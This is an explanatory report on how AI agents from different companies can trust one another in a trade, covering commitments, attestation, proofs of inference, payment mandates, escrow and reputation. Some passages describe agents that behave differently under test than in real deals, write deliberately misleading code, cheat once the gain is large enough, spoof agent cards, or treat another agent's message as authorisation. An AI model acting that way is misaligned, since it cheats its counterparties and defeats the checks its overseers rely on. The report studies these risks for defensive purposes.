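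Testing an agent can fail to show how it will act in a real trade. The pump maker might send the tractor maker's program a hundred trial orders and find that it ships the bearings every time. But if the program can tell a trial from a real order, it can pass every test and still keep the bearings after the pump maker pays for them.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each program received a clue about which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the clue removed.

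At 47% transparency, programs that required 80% confidence all defected in every equilibrium. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed 14% transparency, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures are for clues based on how the programs behave, and other programs would have other thresholds. But the jump suggests that a company could reveal a good deal about its program without gaining any trust, and then gain a lot by revealing slightly more.

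### How well language models read strategies

Language models can read code without a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. This would make program equilibrium more practical, but a model can misinterpret the code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how often models misread strategies. The models read 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying mainly on descriptive names.

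This accuracy may be good enough for small deals. If 12% of the programs that the pump maker trusted defected, it would average 1.76 per deal, compared with 1 from mutual defection. But the people who wrote these 239 programs were not trying to fool a language model. A dishonest seller would look for code that the buyer's model misreads and use it every time. The test also did not measure how a program responds to an opponent that reads its code, which is the main difficulty in program equilibrium. Models have become considerably better at reading code since o4-mini, and presumably also at writing misleading code.

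In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs itself. Two agents each submitted a Python program that could read the other's code. The programs played ten rounds of a game, and the agents then saw each other's code and could rewrite their own, for ten versions in all. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

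The deceptive agents wrote more programs that tried to exploit the opponent, and only they regularly used code designed to mislead. But they did not do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, when more successful types spread, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents could each sustain itself. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both other types.

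These results provide little evidence about a single deal between strangers. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents mostly settled on variants of tit for tat, which relies only on what the opponent did in earlier rounds. Such cooperation depends on repetition, and the pump maker may need to buy bearings only once.

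### Strategies written in English

Glass had players submit short English documents instead of code. In each round, one player is the "dictator" and either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The table shows five of the nine.

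| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other strategy would share with this one | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those that are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Mirror has the same problem as FairBot. When it meets itself, both sharing and taking are consistent with its rule. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBot, but for Mirror the judge chose to share. Glass points out that this choice is a property of the judge and not of the strategy, so two companies relying on Mirror would also have to agree on a judge.

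GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings and matched the original decision in 79 and 78 cases, respectively. This is good evidence that models from different developers can interpret a short policy in the same way, and the format still works after a change of wording that would defeat CliqueBot. But all the disagreements were over borderline cases, and a company that wanted to cheat could write a document full of them.

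Cooperative strategies also came into conflict even though they could read each other. Cooperation coalition punishes unconditional sharers and Chivalry punishes anybody who takes from them, so the two took from each other. A shared language would let two such agents understand why they are in conflict, but it would not resolve the conflict.

The scoring favoured conditional cooperation. Each extra dollar counted for less than the one before, so a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. In the sale of the bearings, each side gains only twice as much from the other's cooperation as it loses by cooperating itself. The judge also carried out every decision, so no player could depart from the policy it had written.

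### When the agent is a large neural network

Most of these programs are a few lines long. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how future AI systems might bind themselves, Leskelä objects that real systems may be nothing like them. Developers train large neural networks whose workings are hard to follow even with full access, whereas early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would have an elegant design that other systems could read. Leskelä gives the example of a worm with only 302 neurons, whose nervous system researchers have mapped but still largely do not understand.

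AI systems may understand each other less well than people do. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together, whereas two companies may train their systems by very different methods. Leskelä also doubts that interpreting a system's decisions is enough to verify what it will do in a particular negotiation, especially if it is more capable than the system inspecting it.

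Simulation avoids part of this problem, because Oesterheld's program runs its opponent's code without having to analyze it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "programs" could be prompts written for language models. If both manufacturers used the same public model, they could exchange prompts and run each other's agents. With a private model, the tractor maker would have to hand over the network or let the pump maker query it, and a query could look different from a real order.

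Leskelä considers several other ways around opacity. Advanced systems might redesign themselves to be readable so that they could make profitable deals. But before the redesign, a system could secretly arrange something in its surroundings that inspecting the new version would not reveal. The systems could also jointly build a much more capable arbitrator to judge whether their commitments are sincere, if the gains from trade covered its cost. Or they could use chains of trust: if A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of past dealings, A and C can verify an agreement through B.

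A simpler reply is that a short program could make the final decision instead of the neural network. The tractor maker's agent could negotiate by any method and then hand control of the shipment to a 20-line program that releases the bearings when the payment clears. The pump maker would need to understand only those 20 lines, so the tractor maker would not have to reveal its negotiating strategy or the lowest price it would accept.

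Leskelä is sceptical of a related idea, in which a system consists of separate modules that others can inspect one at a time. The rest of the system might use a trustworthy module in an underhanded way. A separate program that controls the shipment is less exposed to this, but only under certain assumptions:

- **The program controls everything that matters.** If warehouse staff can take the bearings out through another door, the program guards nothing. The agent and its operator must also be unable to override it.
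- **Its information is accurate.** The program releases whatever is in the crates, even if it is scrap metal.
- **The parties can write the decision down in advance.** "Release on payment" is easy to specify. "Release unless circumstances make this unreasonable" needs judgement, and handing that judgement back to a neural network brings back the opacity.
- **The code on display is the code in charge.** It must also stay in charge until the deal is complete.

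The first three assumptions are easiest to meet when both items in an exchange are digital, such as a payment and a data file. A program can hold both, exchange them, and check that the file is the one the buyer ordered, but someone would still have to physically inspect a shipment of bearings.

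## Proving who is speaking and what is running

To rely on a 20-line program that releases the bearings, the pump maker has to know that the tractor maker is really running it and cannot replace it before the truck leaves. It also has to know that it is dealing with the tractor maker, and that the tractor maker's agent has authority to sell. Each of these facts needs its own kind of proof.

| What the pump maker wants to know | What can prove it | Cost |
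|---|---|---|
| Who sent the message | A digital signature | Less than a millisecond of computing |
| Who authorised it | A signed delegation | A few more signatures |
| Which software is running | Hardware attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof of the computation | Little for attestation, but often 40 to 95 times the original computation for a full proof |
| What that software will do later | None of these alone | – |

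### Signatures and the Agent2Agent protocol

To sign messages, the tractor maker creates a pair of linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.

1. Its agent runs the message through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint.
2. The agent combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature.
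3. The pump maker computes the fingerprint of the message it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

Nobody should be able to produce a signature that passes this check without the private key. The pump maker can also show the signed message to a court or an arbitrator. But a public key is only a number, so the pump maker still has to find out whose it is.

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents from different companies, addresses part of this problem. Google launched it in April 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A moved to the foundation in August, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. The latest version named in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) is 1.0.1, from May.

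Under A2A, each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and its address. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which somebody copies a trusted company's card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. Version 1.0 of the protocol therefore specifies how to sign a card. The owner first puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and then signs it. A client that checks the signature will notice if anyone has changed the address.

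However, signing is optional, and a valid signature does not prove who the signer is. A fraudster can invent a bearings company and sign its card correctly. Ghumare explains that the client has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

The signature also covers only the card. In one of Ghumare's examples, a message to an agent is sent with an access token, a kind of password showing that the sender may use the service. An outsider can't use that token to verify who wrote "we will ship on Tuesday". If the pump maker wants lasting evidence of that promise, it should ask the tractor maker to sign the promise too.

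A2A also gives an agent a standard way to pause a task and ask for permission it lacks. According to Ghumare, the specification includes a warning against treating the pause as permission, or assuming that permission given once covers later messages. A similar rule might have helped the OpenAI agent that took another agent's "GO" for authorisation. But A2A does not specify who may grant permission, and AGNTCY criticises it for leaving open what happens when an agent needs authority it does not have.

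Many companies support the standard without yet using it properly. More than 150 organisations backed it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms*. But API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found in August that only 65 organisations published a card, and that software following the specification could read just ten of those cards.

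### What a payment mandate binds

In a signed delegation, one party signs a statement that gives another limited authority. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this to purchases. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and released version 0.2 at the same time. That version lets an agent buy something when no human is present.

Suppose the pump maker's purchasing manager wants an agent to buy the bearings overnight. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows.

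1. The manager approves two "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. They might allow the agent to buy 4,000 bearings of a certain type for at most $10,000 before Friday. The manager has to do this on a screen that no language model controls. Both mandates include the agent's public key.
2. The tractor maker signs a checkout, which states the exact goods and a price of $9,000.
3. The agent creates two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Each contains the fingerprint of the signed checkout, and the agent signs both with its own key.
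4. The tractor maker checks the mandate for the goods, and the payment provider checks the one for the payment. Both verify the signatures and confirm that the purchase is within the manager's limits. Ordinary code has to do this, even if the company otherwise uses an AI agent.
5. The agent receives a receipt for the purchase and another for the payment.

Including the agent's key means that a thief who copies an open mandate cannot spend the money without also stealing the private key.

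The mandates limit what the agent can spend and make it hard for the pump maker to deny later that it authorised the purchase, but they do not oblige the agent to buy anything. The signed checkout proves what the tractor maker offered, but nothing in AP2 makes the tractor maker ship. The documents can serve as evidence in a dispute, though the specification leaves the procedure for resolving it to others. AP2 therefore gives stronger support to the buyer's promise to pay than to the seller's promise to deliver.

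Some of its protection also depends on the agent following the rules. After presenting an open mandate, an agent must not present another until it receives a rejection, because it could otherwise use one approval for several purchases. A dishonest agent, or a second copy with the same key, could break this rule by going to two sellers at once. The payment provider could catch the second purchase if it kept a record of the first.

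There is little practical experience with any of this. In late July 2026, the website-analysis company Lumar said AP2 was still in early pilots and that it knew of no verified production deployment by an outside company.

### How a chip can attest to its software

A signature proves that somebody used the tractor maker's key, but not which program used it. Some processors can provide evidence of the program's identity, called an attestation.

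1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the protected program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded.
3. The pump maker sends a new random number, so that the tractor maker can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint together with the random number.
5. The pump maker checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has read.

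*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this route as fast. The chip runs the program much as usual and signs only a short statement about it, so attestation would suit the 20-line release program well. But the guarantee fails if the manufacturer's keys leak, the chip's own software has a flaw, or an attacker extracts the chip's secrets.

A large neural network's fingerprint identifies the model but doesn't show how it behaves. Still, if the pump maker has tested the tractor maker's model, an attestation would show whether the tractor maker has replaced it since.

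### How a proof of computation works

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI company can use one to prove that a particular model wrote a reply without revealing the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. This doesn't require a special chip to certify the result.

1. The company publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a fingerprint that fixes them, so the company cannot later pretend that it used others.
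2. After the model has replied, the company's software rewrites the computation as a large set of equations. The equations cover every intermediate value, and they hold only if every step was correct.
3. The software proves that it knows values that satisfy all the equations. A hash function supplies the random questions that a checker would otherwise have to ask, so the result is a file that anybody can check.

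Most of a model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum. Many systems check these sums with a method called sumcheck. In a simplified version, suppose the company has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4 and falsely claims they add up to 15 instead of 14.

1. The checker asks for the total of each half. The true totals are 8 and 6. To reach 15, the company has to lie about at least one of them, so it answers 8 and 7.
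2. The checker draws a straight line through the two answers, placing the first at *t* = 0 and the second at *t* = 1. The company's line is 8 − *t*, while the true line is 8 − 2*t*.
3. The checker picks a random point, such as *t* = 10. The company's line gives −2 there, and the true line gives −12.
4. The company now has to defend −2 as the total of a list half as long. The checker forms this list by multiplying the first half by −9 and the second by 10 and adding them, which gives −7 and −5. Their total is −12, so the company still has to defend a false claim.
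5. They repeat this until one number is left, which the checker can compare with the commitment.

The two lines meet only at *t* = 0, so the lie survives a round only if the random point is 0. Real systems choose the point from an enormous range, which makes this extremely unlikely. Each round halves the list, so a sum of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds. Zero-knowledge systems also hide the values that this exchange would otherwise reveal.

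### What proofs cost now

These proofs have become much faster to produce. In November 2025, *DiFR* still cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The estimate assumed that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would prove each token separately for a model with 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, newer systems can prove a whole sequence at once.

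In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a system that proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an approach that requires less computation, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only some of them for checking.

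| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides all weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
| Lightweight proofs | Llama 2, 7 billion | About 0.006 s | 3.4 MB | 0.012 s | No |

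The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve also works on many requests at once, so a single proof takes longer than nine seconds to arrive.

Generating a proof with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model efficiently, and with Sable it takes 41 to 50 times as much. That is too much computation to prove every message in a busy chat service, but two companies may need to prove only the final offer. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which hardly matters in a $9,000 sale.

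The proofs' limited scope is a bigger obstacle than their price. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and it proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and chooses its words without randomness, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains. Companies normally run models differently. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with this version, and none matched that version's preferred word at every position. To use such proofs, a company would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check that gives less assurance.

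By default, a FlashProve proof also checks only one token. An optional setting checks the whole reply, but Solberg points out that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Suppose the tractor maker's model writes, "We will ship on Tuesday unless another buyer offers more." The tractor maker could delete everything after "Tuesday" and still have a valid proof. Sable checks where the reply ends, but it does not hide the weights, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public.

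### Proving where an offer came from

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system, separate from Anthropic's, that would work with models as companies normally run them. Its proofs also cover the instructions a model received. Suppose the tractor maker's agent uses a commercial model with the instruction "Never offer goods that you have promised to another buyer". The agent could prove the origin of its offer as follows.

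1. The AI company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing words.
2. The tractor maker puts its own instruction in the visible part of the request. If the instruction were hidden, the pump maker would know that it had stayed the same but not what it was.
3. The pump maker contributes a new random number to the request, so that the tractor maker cannot pass off an old reply as a new one.
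4. The model writes "4,000 bearings for $9,000, shipping on Tuesday". Meanwhile, software records intermediate values without changing how the model runs.
5. The AI company's software commits to this record. A hash of the commitment then selects random parts of the computation, and the software proves that they are correct apart from normal rounding.
6. The pump maker checks the proof on an ordinary computer, using the published commitment, the request and the offer.
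7. The tractor maker signs the offer. The proof shows which model wrote the text, but only the signature shows that the company stands behind it.

The random checks are very good at catching large-scale cheating. If the AI company secretly used a cheaper model, nearly every part of the computation would be wrong. Even if only half were wrong, each check would miss the problem with probability 1/2, and 105 checks would all miss it with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>. A cheater who could try 2<sup>64</sup> times would still have only about a 2<sup>−41</sup> chance of success, less than one in a trillion.

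They are poor at catching small changes. Song accepts that, at the default setting, a provider could replace almost half of the words in every reply and might still pass. A one-word change from "Thursday" to "Tuesday" could therefore go unnoticed. This matters less if the tractor maker has signed the offer, because the company is then answerable for the final text, whoever wrote it.

The system is also far from ready. One complete test took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, though checking the finished proof took 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet proved that the fast version keeps secret everything it should.

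### What happens after the proof

Even a perfect proof of the offer concerns something that has already happened. By the time the pump maker pays, the tractor maker may have done any of the following:

- **Changed the instruction.** Five minutes after making the offer, the operator could tell the agent to sell to the highest bidder.
- **Used a second copy.** Another copy of the agent, which knows nothing of the first offer, could sell the same bearings to someone else.
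- **Switched the agent off.** Nobody would then be there to arrange the shipment.
- **Selected the offer.** The operator could request many offers and send only the one it liked best. Each would have a valid proof.
- **Supplied false facts.** The proof shows that the model received a stock figure of 4,000, but not that the bearings exist. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside data.

Attestation can solve some of these problems if the attested program holds a key that never leaves the protected hardware. Suppose the warehouse releases the bearings only on an order signed with that key. The tractor maker can no longer change the program's instructions unnoticed, because the changed program would have a different fingerprint and no access to the key. A second agent could sell the same bearings but could not get them released. The program would still need a reliable record of what it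 had already sold, which the tractor maker could not restore to an earlier version.

This arrangement is close to a real commitment because it restricts what the company can do later, but only as long as the warehouse staff obey the program.

Whoever controls a machine's power can still stop an attested program. Nvidia's H100 processor is not meant to withstand denial of service, which includes making a machine unavailable, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The companies can reduce the damage by deciding in advance what happens if the program stops responding, for example with an escrow that returns the payment if the bearings have not left by Tuesday night.

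### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is paying for work on these problems. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the second version of ARIA's programme thesis, proposes building infrastructure that lets agents make contracts with each other securely and without intermediaries. ARIA uses "contract" broadly enough to include a security protocol. The programme leaves others to make agents more capable or more faithful to their users, because ARIA thinks secure coordination can improve even among "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

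ARIA hopes to exploit abilities such as making verifiable commitments. An agent might prove that it has erased some data, changed its goal or given up certain options. In one of ARIA's examples, a lender's agent examines a customer's financial history and then proves that it has deleted the data.

The programme has three tracks: an "Arena" for competitions between agents, funding for open-source tools, and support for basic research. The tools ARIA wants include contract languages that would cover verification, logging and dispute resolution. ARIA has not decided whether agents should negotiate in ordinary language or a more restricted form, and lists this as a research question.

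ARIA suggests using secure hardware now for deals of little value, and reserving cryptographic proofs for higher-stakes deals where the computation is small or the parties can tolerate the extra cost. At a few cents per proof, the sale of the bearings could already qualify for them.

ARIA published the first version of the thesis in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. The programme has nearly £50 million, and applications for the tools and research tracks are open. The Arena is due to start in early 2027 at a physical site in the UK, where agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful businesses, while others will earn rewards for finding ways to attack them.

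## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A cryptographic proof can show who made a promise and which program wrote it, but the tractor maker may still earn more by keeping the bearings. People have long dealt with this problem by trading repeatedly, asking about each other's records, or giving a third party power over the money or the goods. Each of these arrangements changes what a company gains by cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as before:

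| | Tractor maker cooperates | Tractor maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Pump maker defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Trading more than once

Suppose that after each sale there is a probability δ of another one, and that both companies follow a strategy called grim trigger. They cooperate until either defects, and then defect forever.

1. If both keep cooperating, each gets 2 from this sale, 2δ on average from the next, 2δ² from the one after, and so on. The total is 2/(1 − δ).
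2. A company that defects gets 3 now and 1 from every later sale, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total.
3. Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

When δ is exactly 1/2, the companies can expect one more sale, so a company that cheats gains 1 now and can expect to lose 1 later. With these payoffs, tit for tat needs the same probability.

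Both companies must be unsure which sale will be the last. If they knew, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that sale. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the sale before it, and so on back to the first.

Reputation can replace repeated dealings with the same partner. If future customers can see that the tractor maker cheated and treat it accordingly, the same calculation applies, with δ as the chance of another sale to any customer. But those customers also need to know why a company defected. If the tractor maker once refused to ship to a notorious non-payer, a record showing only the refusal makes the company look like a cheat.

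### Deposits, escrow and mediators

Companies that will never trade again can each leave a deposit with a third party, which hands it to the other company if the depositor defects. A deposit of 1.5 changes the payoffs as follows:

| | Tractor maker cooperates | Tractor maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Pump maker defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each company now gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. With a deposit of *d*, a company facing a cooperator gets 3 − *d* by defecting and 2 by cooperating. A company facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and *d* by cooperating. Any deposit above 1 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. This assumes that the third party notices every breach. If it misses some, the deposit has to be larger, as with penalties for lying.

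Escrow requires no money beyond the price. The pump maker pays a third party, which passes the money on once the bearings arrive. If the tractor maker keeps the bearings, the pump maker gets a refund and each company ends up with 1, as if there had been no sale. The tractor maker can no longer earn 3 by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes ERC-8183, a proposed standard that provides escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. A client funds a task, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides who gets the money, so both sides have to trust the evaluator.

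A mediator makes the moves for anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both companies if both delegate, but will defect for a company that delegates alone. The table shows the pump maker's payoffs.

| | Tractor maker delegates | Tractor maker cooperates by itself | Tractor maker defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Pump maker cooperates by itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
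| Pump maker defects by itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative. The mediator works like a program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, but the companies don't have to read each other's code. However, they must give the mediator control of the payment and the bearings.

### How well language models use these arrangements

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which they counted as two models because they ran it with and without reasoning. The models played four games:

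- the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above
- a public goods game with three players
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more and the other whether to share the returns
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by slightly undercutting each other

Each model played with every other model and with copies of itself, and made more than 8,500 decisions. Each was prompted to maximise its own points.

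Under repetition, there was an 80% chance of another round, and players saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record. A richer version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed either a rule for the mediator or a contract that set payments between players based on their moves. The players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winning proposal.

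The table shows the share of the gain from full cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% means that every model defects. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 99% |
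| Reputation, simple | 32% | 41% | – |
| Reputation, richer | 23% | 36% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 100% |

These differences are surprising because all of these arrangements allow full cooperation in theory. Tewolde and colleagues proved that when a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, players can reach the better outcome in equilibrium with a mediator or a contract. They can also reach it through repetition or the richer form of reputation, if another round is likely enough.

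The proof uses strategies similar to grim trigger. For contracts, all players propose and vote for a contract that makes defection unprofitable, and they return to the bad equilibrium if any other contract wins. With the simple form of reputation, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that players would not want to carry out.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it. In these four games, it is still an equilibrium for every player to reject any contract and defect.

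Contracts required the least from the models because one good proposal was enough. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time, and a model then only had to notice that cooperating had a higher payoff. Mediators did less well, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

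With repetition or reputation, each model had to find a good strategy by itself and expect the others to do the same. The models were poor at using reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They did worse when they had more information about the past. In the prisoner's dilemma, they tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

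The averages combine models that benefited unequally. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning achieved 114% of the gain from full cooperation and Claude achieved 56%, though Claude's results varied widely. A contract can therefore secure cooperation and still leave one side with much less of the gain than the other.

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, but the gap between 23% and 80% is too large to be noise. A more important limitation is that enforcement was free and perfect. The software saw every move and applied the contract exactly, whereas in a real delivery of bearings somebody would have to check the crate.

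### Agents that wait for the right moment to cheat

The prospect of future business stops deterring an agent from cheating once the gain from cheating exceeds what that business is worth. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with agents built for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to make progress. These agents, which predate today's language models, negotiated without English by agreeing on contracts that restricted which moves each side could make in the next turn.

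Agents that could make binding contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. When contracts were not binding, agents that broke them whenever it seemed useful won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them.

The researchers then tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others also tried to reduce the cheat's chance of winning, even if this put them at some disadvantage. When most players punished cheats in this second way, habitual cheats won less often than the punishers.

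Finally, the researchers optimised a cheat to play against six punishers. It learned to wait until it had much to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. When it cheated, it was on average about 20 turns before the end of a game that lasted more than 100. It won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishers, so punishment removed most of the advantage of cheating. But punishing also hurt the punishers, and Kramár and colleagues warn that agents that keep learning might stop punishing.

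A nearly perfect record therefore does not guarantee that a seller will keep its next promise, especially if that promise covers an unusually large order. Gatta and colleagues point out that a good reputation also attracts more business, which gives an agent more to steal. In their main example, an agent can either earn a 6% fee on the business it handles or steal 70% of one period's business and start again under a new name.

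Suppose the agent values income in each period at 90% of income in the period before. If it handles the same amount of business every period, indefinitely, and earns a 6% fee, its fees are worth 6%/(1 − 0.9), or 60% of one period's business. If starting again costs little, the agent does better by stealing, and the amount it gains grows with its reputation. At 95% instead of 90%, the fees are worth 120% of one period's business, and the agent does better by staying honest.

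A deposit that grows with the agent's business can make up the difference. But honest agents have to tie up money too, and in this model a larger deposit can lead them to put less effort into their work.

### When a new name is cheap

Grim trigger punishes a cheat forever, but only if other players recognise the cheat. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when players can drop a bad reputation by changing their names. In their model, members of a large population meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each payoff is 1 less than in the bearings sale, so the results apply directly to that sale.

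If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who has just cheated. But if players can change names at will, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so established players have to treat newcomers badly enough to make a fresh start unattractive. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues".

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer has to cooperate, and the established player has to defect about 58% of the time. This reduces the average payoff from 2 to about 1.95. The average loss is small, but it falls on honest newcomers, who get 0 instead of 2 when the established player defects.

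Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than distrusting all newcomers. Players could distrust newcomers only after somebody has defected, but in a large market somebody defects by mistake in almost every round.

One operator can also run AI agents under many names and have them praise each other, which is called a Sybil attack. Evidence of this comes from ERC-8004, a system of public registries for AI agents that has run on Ethereum since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 agents registered on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

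| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers that showed signs of a Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings without these reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry prevents owners and authorised operators from rating their own agents, but they can still rate them under another name. Reviewers do not have to prove that they dealt with the agent. A single extreme rating can also distort an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

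A buyer can reduce this problem by relying on its own network. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by tracing payments back to sellers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks, manipulating these ratings cost 20% of the affected buyers' total spending. But the data covered 66 million payments averaging about nine cents each, so the results may not apply to a $9,000 order. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a reputation score doesn't limit how much money a buyer puts at risk.

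### Tying an agent to somebody who can pay

Another solution is to attach reputation to whoever runs the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking each agent to a human principal, the person it acts for. Others can then see when several agents share a principal and disregard the praise those agents give each other.

This should work well for the tractor maker, which can easily rename its agent but would find it much harder to replace its factory and customers. It works less well against a fraudster who can set up a new company for each deal.

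Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees, which make a new name expensive. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude honest players who are poor. An alternative is a deposit that cheats forfeit, though somebody then has to decide who cheated.

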